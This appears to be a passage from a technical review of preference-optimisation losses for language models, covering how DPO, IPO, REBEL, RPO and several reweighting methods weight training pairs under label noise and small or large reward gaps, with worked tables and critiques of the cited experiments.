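The logistic weight never exceeds 1, however badly the policy misranks the pair. For well-ranked pairs, it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each further unit of $u$, without reaching zero. The exponential loss gives well-ranked pairs nearly the same weight, but its weight on misranked pairs has no upper limit. At $u=-5$ the weight is 148, so a single badly misranked pair can dominate a batch.

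The hinge loss gives a pair full weight until $u$ reaches 1 and zero weight after that. Under the squared loss, the weight is proportional to the distance from the target and changes sign there. As a result, a correctly ranked pair at $u=5$, at the right-hand end of the table, shrinks the margin, and its effect is larger than that of a misranked pair at $u=-2$.

The Savage weight peaks at 0.30 when $u=-0.69$ and falls on both sides, down to 0.013 at $u=-5$. A convex loss's pair weight never increases as $u$ grows, so it can't fall as $u$ becomes more negative. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos deliberately gave up convexity in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* (2008), and their classifier was less sensitive to outliers than AdaBoost and two similar methods. In preference data, though, the Savage loss gives the same small weight to outliers that are mislabelled and to those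 that are correctly labelled but hard for the policy.

### The two effects of β

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the unscaled margin $\rho$ has magnitude $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, so $\beta$ multiplies the gradient and also sets how quickly the weight changes with $\rho$.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) isolates the multiplying factor. At the start of training the push on $\rho$ is $\beta/2$, so the first gradient should be proportional to $\beta$. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by plain stochastic gradient descent with values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.01, and the size of the first gradient divided by $\beta$ was constant to within about 2%. At very small $\beta$ the policy barely left the reference, although a small $\beta$ is supposed to permit more movement. AdamW, an optimiser that rescales updates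 by the size of recent gradients, hides part of this effect, but Kruzhilov still saw it at very small $\beta$.

Dividing the DPO loss by $\beta$ would remove the factor of $\beta$ from the gradient without changing the optimum, and Kruzhilov proposes a normalised loss of this kind. As $\beta$ approaches zero, that loss becomes linear in the margin, so every pair gets the same constant weight. He treats this limit as a less regularised regime and doesn't recommend it as the default. This is consistent with Rafailov and colleagues' finding that the model degenerated without the weight.

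For IPO, the effect of the coefficient depends on how the loss is written. In the form $(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$, the initial gradient with respect to $\rho$ has magnitude $1/\tau$, so reducing $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes it ten times larger. In the classification form $(\beta\rho-1)^2$, the initial magnitude is $2\beta$, so the same reduction in $\beta$ makes it ten times smaller. A learning rate tuned at one value of the coefficient therefore won't suit another, and whether it is too high or too low depends on which form the code uses.

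A larger $\beta$ also narrows the transition. At $\beta=0.1$ the DPO weight falls from 0.88 to 0.12 as $\rho$ goes from −20 to 20, while at $\beta=1$ the same fall occurs between −2 and 2. Yang and colleagues describe DPO as a smoothed hinge with a corner at $\rho=0$, which gets sharper as $\beta$ increases. They conclude that DPO's target is the reference policy's log-odds, even where those favour the rejected response. This is true of the hard hinge, but at any finite $\beta$ the DPO weight at the corner is still half its maximum, so training continues to raise $\rho$ past 0.

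### The first step

When training starts from the reference policy, $u$ is initially 0 for every pair, so any loss that depends only on $u$ initially gives every pair the same weight. This weight is 0.5 for DPO and 2 for IPO. A pair of near-equal responses therefore counts as much at the start as a pair in which one response is far better.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, write out what this implies for the whole dataset. The first full-batch DPO gradient is

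$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\text{average of }\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\;-\;\text{average of }\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big).$$

At this step, the DPO update depends only on the two averages, not on which rejected response is paired with which chosen one. It is the same as the unweighted version's update at half the learning rate. The pairing affects the update once the margins differ.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because the bracketed vector can be much longer for one pair than for another. The weights also stay equal for only one batch, because updating the model on some pairs shifts the margins of all the others.

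Losses without a reference policy weight pairs unequally from the start. In the running example, with the same settings as before, the pair's initial weight is 0.88 in CPO's preference term and 0.69 in SimPO. SimPO also divides each response's gradient in the bracket by that response's length, so a token in the 200-token rejected response has 1.5 times the coefficient of a token in the 300-token chosen one.

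REBEL and RPO use the reward gap from the first step. The next table compares a small-gap pair ($\Delta r = 0.1$) with a large-gap pair ($\Delta r = 3$), using a reward scale of 1.

| Loss | Pair weight | Gap 0.1, first step | Gap 3, first step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(-u)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IPO | $2(1-u)$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| REBEL | $2(\Delta r-u)$ | 0.2 | 6 | 30 |
| RPO, Bernoulli KL | $\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(u)$ | 0.025 | 0.45 | 18 |

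REBEL's initial weight is proportional to the gap, so one pair with a gap of 3 has as much weight as thirty pairs with a gap of 0.1. A pair with a gap of 30 would have ten times the weight of a pair with a gap of 3. Under the Bernoulli KL, the initial weight can't exceed 0.5, and a gap of 3 already gives 90% of that. Sun and colleagues derive the KL weight for any number of responses. Each response's coefficient is the difference between two softmax probabilities, one computed from the policy's implicit rewards and one from the reward model's scores. With two responses, this reduces to the expression in the table.

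Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), an iterative method that uses win rates as rewards, has a loss of the same type. Two win rates differ by at most 1, so without rescaling, a pair's initial weight could be at most $\sigma(1)-\frac12 \approx 0.23$. The practical version, described by Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, avoids this limit by keeping only pairs with a large difference in ratings, treating their target win probability as approximately 1, and training on them with the DPO loss. Each pair therefore starts with a weight of 0.5.

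DPO's equal weights don't mean that the reward gap has no effect on it. Under the Bradley-Terry model the better response wins a fraction $\sigma(\Delta r)$ of the labels. When $u$ is measured in favour of the better response, DPO's average push towards that response is

$$\sigma(\Delta r)\,\sigma(-u) - \sigma(-\Delta r)\,\sigma(u) = \sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(u).$$

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves this identity, which gives the RPO weight from the table, as a lemma. DPO reaches that weight by averaging opposing pushes. Among 1,000 pairs with a gap of 0.1, about 525 labels push by 0.5 towards the better response and 475 push by 0.5 away from it. The net push is 25 out of a total of 500, with a standard deviation of about 16 from chance variation in the labels. Given accurate scores, RPO produces the same net push of 25 without any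 opposing pushes. DPO's averaging also works only when the policy responds to these pairs in the same way.

### Two pairs through ten updates

We can follow the weights beyond the first step for the same small-gap and large-gap pairs, both correctly labelled, if we make three simplifications. First, each pair's bracket stays fixed during training, as in the feature model that Cai and colleagues use to analyse DPO. Second, the two brackets have the same length and are at right angles, so a step on one pair doesn't move the other. Third, each update is plain gradient descent on both pairs.

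Each update then raises $u$ by $c\,(-f'(u))$, where $c$ is $\eta\beta^2$ times the squared length of the bracket. Setting $c=1$ for DPO and RPO and $c=0.25$ for the two squared losses gives DPO and IPO the same first step. The table shows $u$ after 1, 2, 5 and 10 updates.

| Loss and pair | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, either pair | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.60 | 2.26 | none |
| IPO, either pair | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1 |
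| REBEL, gap 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| REBEL, gap 3 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 3 |
| RPO (KL), gap 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.076 | 0.094 | 0.1 |
| RPO (KL), gap 3 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 1.44 | 1.99 | 3 |

Under DPO, the small-gap pair overshoots its true gap on the first update. After ten updates, the policy implies a 91% chance of winning for a response that only 52.5% of annotators would prefer. The weight has fallen to 0.09 by then but stays above zero, so $u$ keeps growing. It reaches about 4.6 after 100 updates, and each further tenfold increase in the number of updates adds roughly 2.3. The large-gap pair follows the same path but passes its true gap of 3 around update 21, so no single stopping time is right for both pairs.

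IPO stops at the same $u$ for both pairs, which is too far for the small-gap pair and not far enough for the large-gap pair. REBEL halves the remaining distance at every update and ends at the correct gap for each pair. The KL version of RPO converges to the same values as REBEL but approaches the larger one slowly. At $u=2$, the implied win probability is 88% and the target is 95%, so the weight is only 0.07.

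With separate pairs and these step sizes, no margin overshoots a finite target. In a real run, the pairs share the model's parameters, so updates on other pairs can push a margin past its target. The next table gives the pair weights after such a shift.

| Pair and position | DPO | IPO | REBEL | RPO (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 0.1, now at $u=0.5$ | 0.38 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.10 |
| Gap 3, now at $u=2$ | 0.12 | −2 | 2 | 0.07 |

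On the small-gap pair, the REBEL and RPO weights turn negative, while DPO and IPO keep widening the margin. On the large-gap pair, only the IPO weight turns negative. A negative weight swaps the roles of the two responses, so the negative gradient then applies to the chosen one.

These shifts matter because many runs are short. Gao and colleagues trained their DPO baseline for one pass over the data, so each pair contributed a single gradient, whose weight depended on how far earlier batches had already moved the pair's margin. A DPO pair that resembles many earlier ones gets a low weight if its label agrees with theirs and a high weight if it doesn't.

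### The effect of a flipped label

A flipped label swaps the two responses, which changes the sign of $u$ and of the bracket. Let $v$ be the scaled margin in favour of the truly better response. A correct label pushes the policy towards that response with weight $-f'(v)$, and a flipped label pushes it away with weight $-f'(-v)$.

At the first step $v$ is 0 and the two weights are equal, so one flipped label cancels one correct label on the same comparison. If the large-gap pair in the example has only a flipped label, ten DPO updates take $v$ to −2.26. This implies a 9% chance that the better response wins, when the true chance is 95%. IPO stops at −1, which implies a 27% chance.

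Later in training the weights are no longer equal. Suppose the policy has learned from other pairs to favour the better response by $v=3$ and is then trained on a new pair of the same kind. The last column of the table gives the average push towards the better response when 10% of labels are flipped, and the correction methods in the lower rows assume that same rate.

| Loss | Weight, correct label | Weight, flipped label | Net push |
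|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.047 | 0.95 | −0.053 |
| Hinge | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Squared (IPO) | −4 | 8 | −4.4 |
| Exponential | 0.050 | 20 | −2.0 |
| Savage | 0.004 | 0.086 | −0.005 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.053 | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Robust DPO | 0.17 | 1.08 | 0.047 |
| Exact noisy-label likelihood | 0.042 | 0.26 | 0.012 |
| Sigmoid, $f(u)=\sigma(-u)$ | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.036 |

Under DPO, the flipped label has twenty times the weight of the correct one. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and *ROPO* (2024) both treat this as a defect, because the strongest updates go to the pairs whose labels are most suspect. The same weighting also lets DPO recover the reward gap from noisy comparisons. With 10% of labels flipped, the updates balance at $v=2.2$, where nine correct labels with a weight of 0.1 offset one flipped label with a weight of 0.9. Whether 2.2 is the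 right answer depends on why the labels disagree, which the labels themselves don't show. It is right if the minority labels reflect real disagreement between annotators, but too low if they are clerical errors on a pair about which everyone agrees.

The objection is stronger when the policy can fit the flipped pair separately from the others. The other pairs' gradients then don't offset the gradient from the flipped pair, and that pair's weight stays high until the policy has learned the wrong order.

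One response is to reduce the weight of badly misranked pairs. The Savage loss does this, and *ROPO* adds a term to the DPO loss so that the weight rises at first and then falls as the misranking gets worse. Symmetric losses, such as the sigmoid loss in the last row, also give a correct and a flipped label on the same comparison the same weight, because $f(u)+f(-u)$ is constant. Flipping 10% of labels at random then multiplies the average gradient by 0.8 without changing its direction. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies this class as an alternative to the convex losses of Tang and colleagues. As with the Savage loss, hard pairs with correct labels lose influence too.

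Conservative and robust DPO instead add a constant to the DPO weight. With an assumed flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the conservative weight is $\sigma(-u)-\varepsilon$ and the robust weight is $\sigma(-u)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the constants are −0.1 and +0.125. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) acknowledges that robust DPO pushes harder in the wrong direction on a flipped pair, but argues that it moves faster in the right direction on average because fewer than half the labels are flipped. In the table, robust DPO's net push of 0.047 equals DPO's weight on clean labels.

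The exact likelihood of a noisy label gives a weight with a different shape from DPO's. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weight peaks at 0.5 when $u=-1.1$ and declines as $u$ falls further, because a label that the policy strongly contradicts has probably been flipped. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) derives a loss from the same kind of likelihood, but with a flip probability that varies from pair to pair.

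REBEL and RPO use reward scores instead of labels, so their equivalent of a flipped label is a wrong score. If the reward model scores the large-gap pair at −3 instead of 3, REBEL starts with a weight of −6 and takes the margin to −3, which is worse than ten DPO updates on a flipped label. If the reward model scores the small-gap pair at −0.1 instead of 0.1, the margin ends only 0.2 from the correct value.

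## Small and large reward gaps: reweighting methods and data experiments

At the start of training, DPO and IPO give a near-tie the same weight as a pair with a clear winner. Several methods keep the logistic loss but make the weight depend on the reward gap. Some give more weight to large-gap pairs, others to small-gap pairs. Experiments that split or filter a dataset by gap can help show which works better, but label accuracy, response quality or the number of pairs often changes along with the gap.

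### An offset inside the logistic loss

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell introduced Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset (ODPO) in 2024. It subtracts an offset $\delta$ from the scaled margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(u-\delta), \qquad \delta = \alpha\log(s_w - s_l).$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\alpha = 0$ gives DPO. The pair weight is $\sigma(\delta-u)$ instead of DPO's $\sigma(-u)$. At $\alpha=1$, a pair with gap $g$ starts with a weight of $g/(1+g)$, which is 0.09 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.75 for a gap of 3. DPO starts both at 0.5.

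Under the simplified updates of the previous section, ten ODPO steps take the small-gap pair to $u=0.68$ and the large-gap pair to $u=3.2$, while DPO takes both to 2.26. ODPO has no finite target for a pair with a single label, so both margins keep growing after the tenth step.

The logarithm makes ODPO fairly insensitive to the units of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 adds $2.3\alpha$ to every offset, which acts like a fixed required margin such as SimPO's $\gamma$. In tests on sentiment, toxicity and summarisation, ODPO did better than DPO, especially when there were few preference pairs.

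### MADPO: amplifying small gaps

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes the opposite view, that small-gap pairs contain the most to learn and large-gap pairs invite overfitting. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference data. It then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that depends on the predicted gap:

$$w(\Delta r) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma(c\,\Delta r)}{\sigma(\Delta r)} & \text{if } \Delta r > -\tau,\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

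The coefficient $c$ is above 1 when the gap is smaller than a threshold $\tau$, equal to 1 at $\tau$, and below 1 when the gap is larger. The pair weight is $w\,\sigma(-u)$. A negative $\Delta r$ means that the reward model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one, which contradicts the label.

The next table shows what this does at $u=0$ when $c=4$. The net push is the average push towards the better response when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

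| Size of the gap | $w$, label agrees with reward model | $w$, label contradicts it | Net push, MADPO | Net push, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.84 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.07 | 0.482 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.453 |

At the first step, MADPO pushes almost four times as hard as DPO on a near-tie, although it raises the weight on labels that agree with the reward model by only 14%. Exactly half of the extra push comes from this increase, and the other half comes from lowering the weight on labels that contradict the reward model. "Amplifying small gaps" therefore also discounts the contradicting labels.

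With both effects, the policy's optimal scaled margin for a small-gap pair is $c\,\Delta r$, so a gap of 0.1 gets a target of 0.4. For large gaps, above $\tau$, a contradicting label has a weight of 1, which makes the target $\Delta r + \log w$. Since $w$ is at least one half for a positive gap, this target is at most 0.69 below the true gap. Rho gives $c\,\Delta r$ for large gaps too, where $c$ is below 1 and the target should shrink, but that formula leaves out the contradicting label's weight. For a gap of 8 and $c=0.5$, the target is 7.98 instead of the intended 4.

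The fixed weight of 1 is for stability. Without it, a label could get a weight of about 11,000 when the reward model scores the rejected response 10 points higher than the chosen one. In a stress test, Rho flipped the labels of large-gap pairs until the flipped pairs made up 30% of the data, and turned off gradient clipping. The gradient's size rose by orders of magnitude without the fixed weight, but stayed close to DPO's with it.

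The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 97,712 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged summaries of 1,000 held-out posts. Over a range of sampling temperatures, MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and 65 to 68 points against IPO.

Rho also compared partial versions with the untuned model, measuring net win rates against it. DPO scored 42% to 45%, dampening large gaps alone scored 48% to 52%, and amplifying small gaps alone scored 80% to 83%. The modest effect of dampening fits the calculation above. But the amplification-only version still discounts contradicting labels on small-gap pairs, so the ablation doesn't show which half of the mechanism produced the gain.

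### Margins that depend on the policy's own scores

Some methods described as adapting to "low-gap" data actually adapt to the margin, meaning how far apart the policy itself puts the two responses. β-DPO, an early example from 2024, raises $\beta$ for batches with a large average margin and lowers it for batches with a small one. Rho points out that the formula can produce a negative $\beta$, which would train the policy towards the rejected responses.

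An experiment with low-gap and high-gap data motivated β-DPO, and *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the results. As $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43% to 33% on low-gap data and rose from 7% to 31% on high-gap data. Fan and colleagues ran a similar test of SimPO's required margin $\gamma$ on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49% on low-gap data, but it stayed between 30% and 31% on high-gap data.

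They conclude that low-gap data is more sensitive to $\gamma$, but they used $\beta=2$ for low-gap data and $\beta=10$ for high-gap data. SimPO requires the chosen response to lead the rejected one by $\gamma/\beta$ in average log-probability per token. This required lead fell from 3 to 0.5 in the low-gap runs and from 0.6 to 0.1 in the high-gap runs. A lead of 3 means that the typical token of the chosen response must be 20 times as likely as that of the rejected one, which could ruin training on either kind of data.

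Their own method replaces $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with a ratio. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, and let

$$m = \frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\xi} = \big[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi-m)\big]^2.$$

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The ratio $m$ lies between −1 and 1, and training treats its denominator as a constant. In the running example, the averages are −0.40 and −0.50, so $m$ is $0.1/0.9$, or 0.11.

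Below the target $\xi$, the pair weight with respect to $a_w-a_l$ is $2(\xi-m)/|a_w+a_l|$. It falls linearly as the ratio approaches $\xi$ and is almost zero beyond it, much like the weight in the truncated quadratic loss. The denominator also gives more weight to texts that are very predictable under the policy. For example, a pair with averages of −0.04 and −0.05 has the same ratio as the running example but ten times the weight.

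Fan and colleagues set $\xi$ from the ratios before training, so that 95% of pairs start below it on low-gap datasets and 99.9% on high-gap datasets. They classify a dataset as low-gap or high-gap by the reward model used to build it, arguing that a strong reward model can separate responses of similar quality and so produces small gaps.

AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the tendency of judges to favour long answers. On this measure, ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points across four models. In one ablation, replacing LeakyReLU with a plain square made the loss also penalise ratios above $\xi$, a problem it shares with IPO's squared loss. This cut the win rate of a Llama 3 model from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% it had started at.

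AMaPO also starts from SimPO, but its offset varies from pair to pair. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, write $r$ for the difference between SimPO's scaled, length-averaged log-probabilities, and $\mu$ and $s$ for its mean and standard deviation in the current batch. The loss is $-\log\sigma(r-h)$, with

$$\gamma = \max\!\left(\frac{\mu-r}{s}\,\mu,\;0\right), \qquad h = \begin{cases}\beta e^{\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma>0,\\ 0 & \text{if } \gamma=0.\end{cases}$$

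The pair weight is $\sigma(h-r)$. Because $e^{\gamma}$ is at least 1, the offset $h$ jumps from 0 to about $\beta$ as soon as a pair falls below the batch mean. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1 and $\beta$ is 3, about the best value in the paper's tests, a pair at $r=1.1$ has a weight of 0.25 and a pair at $r=0.9$ has a weight of 0.92. The method gives nearly full weight to every pair below the mean, including those with wrong labels. If the batch mean is negative, the formula applies the offset to the pairs above the mean instead, the reverse of its purpose.

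On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model trained with AMaPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.4%, compared with 22.0% for SimPO and 18.2% for DPO. Deng and colleagues conclude that every component of AMaPO matters, and removing any of them did lower this model's win rate. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, however, removing the rule that sets the offset to zero for well-ranked pairs raised the win rate from 46.1% to 48.6%, although it lowered the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

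### Reliability weights for doubtful labels

A pair that the policy ranks wrongly may be hard, or its label may be wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1 for each pair along with the policy. The probability of the recorded label is the noisy-label likelihood from earlier, but with a separate error rate of $1-w$ for each pair:

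$$q = w\,\sigma(u) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-u),$$

and the pair weight that follows from $-\log q$ is $(2w-1)\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)/q$. At $w=1$ this is the DPO weight. For a pair that the policy contradicts by $u=-3$, the weight falls from 0.95 at $w=1$ to 0 at $w=0.5$ and −0.05 at $w=0$. The negative value means that training now treats the rejected response as the better one.

If the reliability $w$ of each pair were unconstrained, the model could discount any label that contradicted the policy. A penalty on $-\log w$ prevents this. It keeps $w$ at exactly 1 for labels that match the policy's preference or contradict it only mildly, and it flattens for strong contradictions so that a full reversal remains possible. Training starts from an ordinary DPO fit and alternates between updating the reliabilities and updating the policy. Because margins grow during training, the method measures contradictions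 relative to the spread of margins in the dataset.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. Suppose a pair is equally likely to have a faithful or a flipped label, and the true reward gap is known. The best possible test still errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|\Delta r|})$, which is 47.5% for a gap of 0.1 and 4.7% for a gap of 3. Finding every flipped label in a large dataset would require gaps on the order of the logarithm of the number of pairs, which is about 11 for 60,000 pairs.

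At a more realistic flip rate of 10%, a label that contradicts the true gap is more likely to be flipped than faithful only when $e^{|\Delta r|}$ exceeds 9, which means a gap above 2.2. Below that, it is more likely that the annotator really did prefer the worse response. We therefore can't identify which small-gap pairs have clerical errors from single labels.

In language-model tests with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the win rate of reliability-weighted DPO did not fall as more labels were flipped, and it was higher than that of standard DPO trained on the original labels. Undoing the flips alone could not beat DPO on the original labels, so the weights probably also corrected errors in those labels or reduced overfitting.

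### Training on small gaps and large gaps separately

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, split the pairs in UltraFeedback into three sets by the gap between the two responses' ratings. They drew 5,000 pairs at random from each set and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each sample with DPO. Both the raw and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gaps shrank. With small-gap pairs, the loss also fell more slowly, and the model ranked fewer pairs correctly and produced smaller margins.

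The samples were the same size, so the number of pairs cannot explain the result. Label quality still could, because ratings from a language model are noisy and a small error can reverse the order of two nearly tied responses. Opposing labels would cancel much of the gradient, which would also produce slow learning and small margins.

Pang and colleagues suspect instead that small-gap pairs consist of similar responses and cause likelihood displacement. But when they used an embedding model to represent the responses as vectors, the two responses in a pair were on average farther apart when the rating gap was smaller. They attribute this to the limits of the embedding model.

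The paper then proposes MixDPO, a way to use the small-gap pairs. MixDPO first trains on most of UltraFeedback with DPO, starting with the pairs with the largest gaps. It ends with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps, and ignores the rejected ones. In the table, Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts on which a judge compares the policy with an early GPT-4. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10 for short conversations. SelectiveDPO is a 2025 method that discards hard pairs, which it identifies by their DPO loss on held-out data.

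| Training of Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| IPO | 5.9 | 11.6 | 20.6 | 6.01 |
| SimPO | 6.8 | 14.0 | 20.2 | 6.09 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

MixDPO scores highest on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench but 3.8 points below DPO on Arena-Hard, so the paper's claim of a consistent improvement is too strong. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, MixDPO beats DPO on all three benchmarks, although by only 0.2 points on Arena-Hard. The DPO, IPO and SimPO scores come from models that the SimPO team released, so differences in tuning may also contribute to the gaps.

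An ablation provides a cleaner comparison between three runs that shared a DPO stage on sorted data. One run then continued with DPO on the small-gap pairs, one dropped those pairs, and one fine-tuned on their chosen responses. Fine-tuning gave the best length-controlled win rate but changed the raw win rate little. Pang and colleagues note that fine-tuning counteracts DPO's tendency towards long answers, which may account for much of the gain.

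Fine-tuning on chosen responses uses no comparison, so its success doesn't show that the preferences in small-gap pairs are informative. Any 7,387 good responses might have worked as well. The closest thing to a control is a robustness test in which Pang and colleagues swapped two groups of pairs, using those with the smallest gaps for DPO and those with the next-smallest gaps for fine-tuning. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. This is consistent with DPO doing badly on the smallest gaps, but the swap also changed the fine-tuning data, which may have contributed to the drop.

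Raising the threshold for a "small" gap had an even larger effect.

| Pairs sent to fine-tuning | Rough number of pairs | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap below 0.5 | 7,400 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| Gap below 1 | 18,700 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| Gap below 1.5 | 30,700 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1 therefore seem more useful for DPO than for fine-tuning. The amount of fine-tuning could also be the problem. Supervised fine-tuning on all the chosen responses, without DPO, lowered the Llama model's length-controlled win rate to 0.3%.

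The choice of gap measure may also have mattered. When small-gap pairs were selected using a reward model's scores instead of the ratings, MixDPO's length-controlled win rate was 7.1%, below plain DPO. But those runs used a learning rate ten times lower, so the drop may not come from the measure. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3, where all responses came from one model, the two measures gave almost the same win rate, 29.0% with reward scores and 29.5% with new ratings, compared with 19.5% for DPO.

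In a last experiment, Pang and colleagues used DPO to train on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had equal ratings, either both high or both low. The Llama model's length-controlled win rate was 2.7% after training on the high-rated pairs and 2.9% after the low-rated ones, both slightly worse than before training. The Mistral model's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively. When neither response is better, their absolute quality seems to have little effect on DPO's results, though it may still matter when there is a rating gap.

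### Why the two recommendations differ

Pang and colleagues remove the pairs with the smallest gaps from the preference loss, while Rho gives them more weight. Both report large gains over DPO, but they mean different things by "small gap".

Pang and colleagues always treat the higher-rated response as the chosen one and measure the gap as the difference between the two ratings. Their gap can't be negative, so it can't reveal a wrong label. Rho uses labels from people and gaps from a fitted reward model, so the two can disagree. MADPO can therefore reduce the weight of doubtful labels before it increases the weight of the rest. At a gap of 0.5 and $c=4$, a label that agrees with the reward model has 4.5 times the weight of one that contradicts it.

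Both findings could therefore be right. If many small-gap labels are wrong, DPO would learn little from those pairs when they get the same weight as the others, and more once a reward model has filtered out the errors. The reward model learns from the same labels, but it can combine evidence across pairs, so a misleading label on one summary has less influence if hundreds of similar comparisons point the other way.

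The tasks also differ. Summaries of Reddit posts are short and serve one purpose, so a reward model can plausibly rank close candidates by accuracy and concision. UltraFeedback covers many kinds of instruction and draws its responses from a pool of seventeen models, and a half-point difference in rating may reflect little more than taste. Rho tested the policy on the task it was trained for, while Pang and colleagues used general chat benchmarks.

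A version of MADPO that discounts contradicting labels but keeps a weight of 1 on agreeing ones would help decide between these explanations. If it kept most of the gain, label noise would be the main reason small-gap pairs do badly under DPO. If it lost most of the gain, the size of the gradient would matter apart from label noise.

### Filtering by gap

Dropping pairs below some reward gap is simpler than reweighting them. *Less is More* favours this kind of selection, and the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization includes it. At each iteration, the method draws its pairs from several responses by the policy and one by a stronger teacher.

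Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum rating gap between chosen and rejected responses from 1 to 5. The number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 changed by at most 2.4 points. A large-gap pair may be as useful for training as about eighty small-gap pairs. Alternatively, a small sample of any pairs might have done nearly as well, because the policy soon learns what it can from this data. Training on 1,815 pairs drawn at random from the 148,764 would distinguish these explanations. At a fixed batch size, a smaller dataset also means fewer updates per pass, so the strictest filter may have left the policy closer to its starting point.

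Each setting was run only once, and the sweep used a different pipeline from the main experiments, so a difference of 2.4 points could be partly chance. Changing the source of the responses had larger effects. Leaving out the teacher's responses, leaving out pairs from earlier iterations, or accepting only pairs in which the teacher's response won each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. The last result counts against simply preferring large gaps. Pairs won by the teacher, GPT-4o, will usually have larger gaps than pairs of responses from the 8-billion-parameter student, but pairs that the student won or that contained only its own responses were still useful.

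Discarding pairs by other signs of difficulty has given uneven results. SelectiveDPO discards pairs with a high held-out loss. In Pang and colleagues' tests, it nearly doubled DPO's raw win rate on the Llama base model but didn't improve the length-controlled win rate. On the instruction-tuned model, its length-controlled win rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. A high held-out loss may reflect a small reward gap, a wrong label or an unfamiliar subject, so this filter doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

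### Rejected responses from smaller models

Researchers can also widen the gap by taking the rejected responses from a weaker model. Geng and colleagues tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) by training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of responses, one from a 3-billion-parameter model and the other from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both smaller models were weaker than the model being trained, and supervised fine-tuning on such weak responses could make a model worse. Preference training on the pairs still brought the 8-billion-parameter model level across eleven benchmarks with Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data relied on much stronger supervisors.

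This is some of the best evidence that a policy can learn something from the difference between two responses that it can't learn from either response alone. It complements Pang and colleagues' equal-rating experiment, where the policy learned almost nothing from good responses with equal ratings. Olmo 3's preference pairs use the same idea, but with models that differ much more in size.

Cai and colleagues argue for drawing rejected responses from smaller models. In their formula for the first DPO step, using a weaker model changes the average gradient of the rejected responses, and therefore the direction of the update, without changing any pair's weight.

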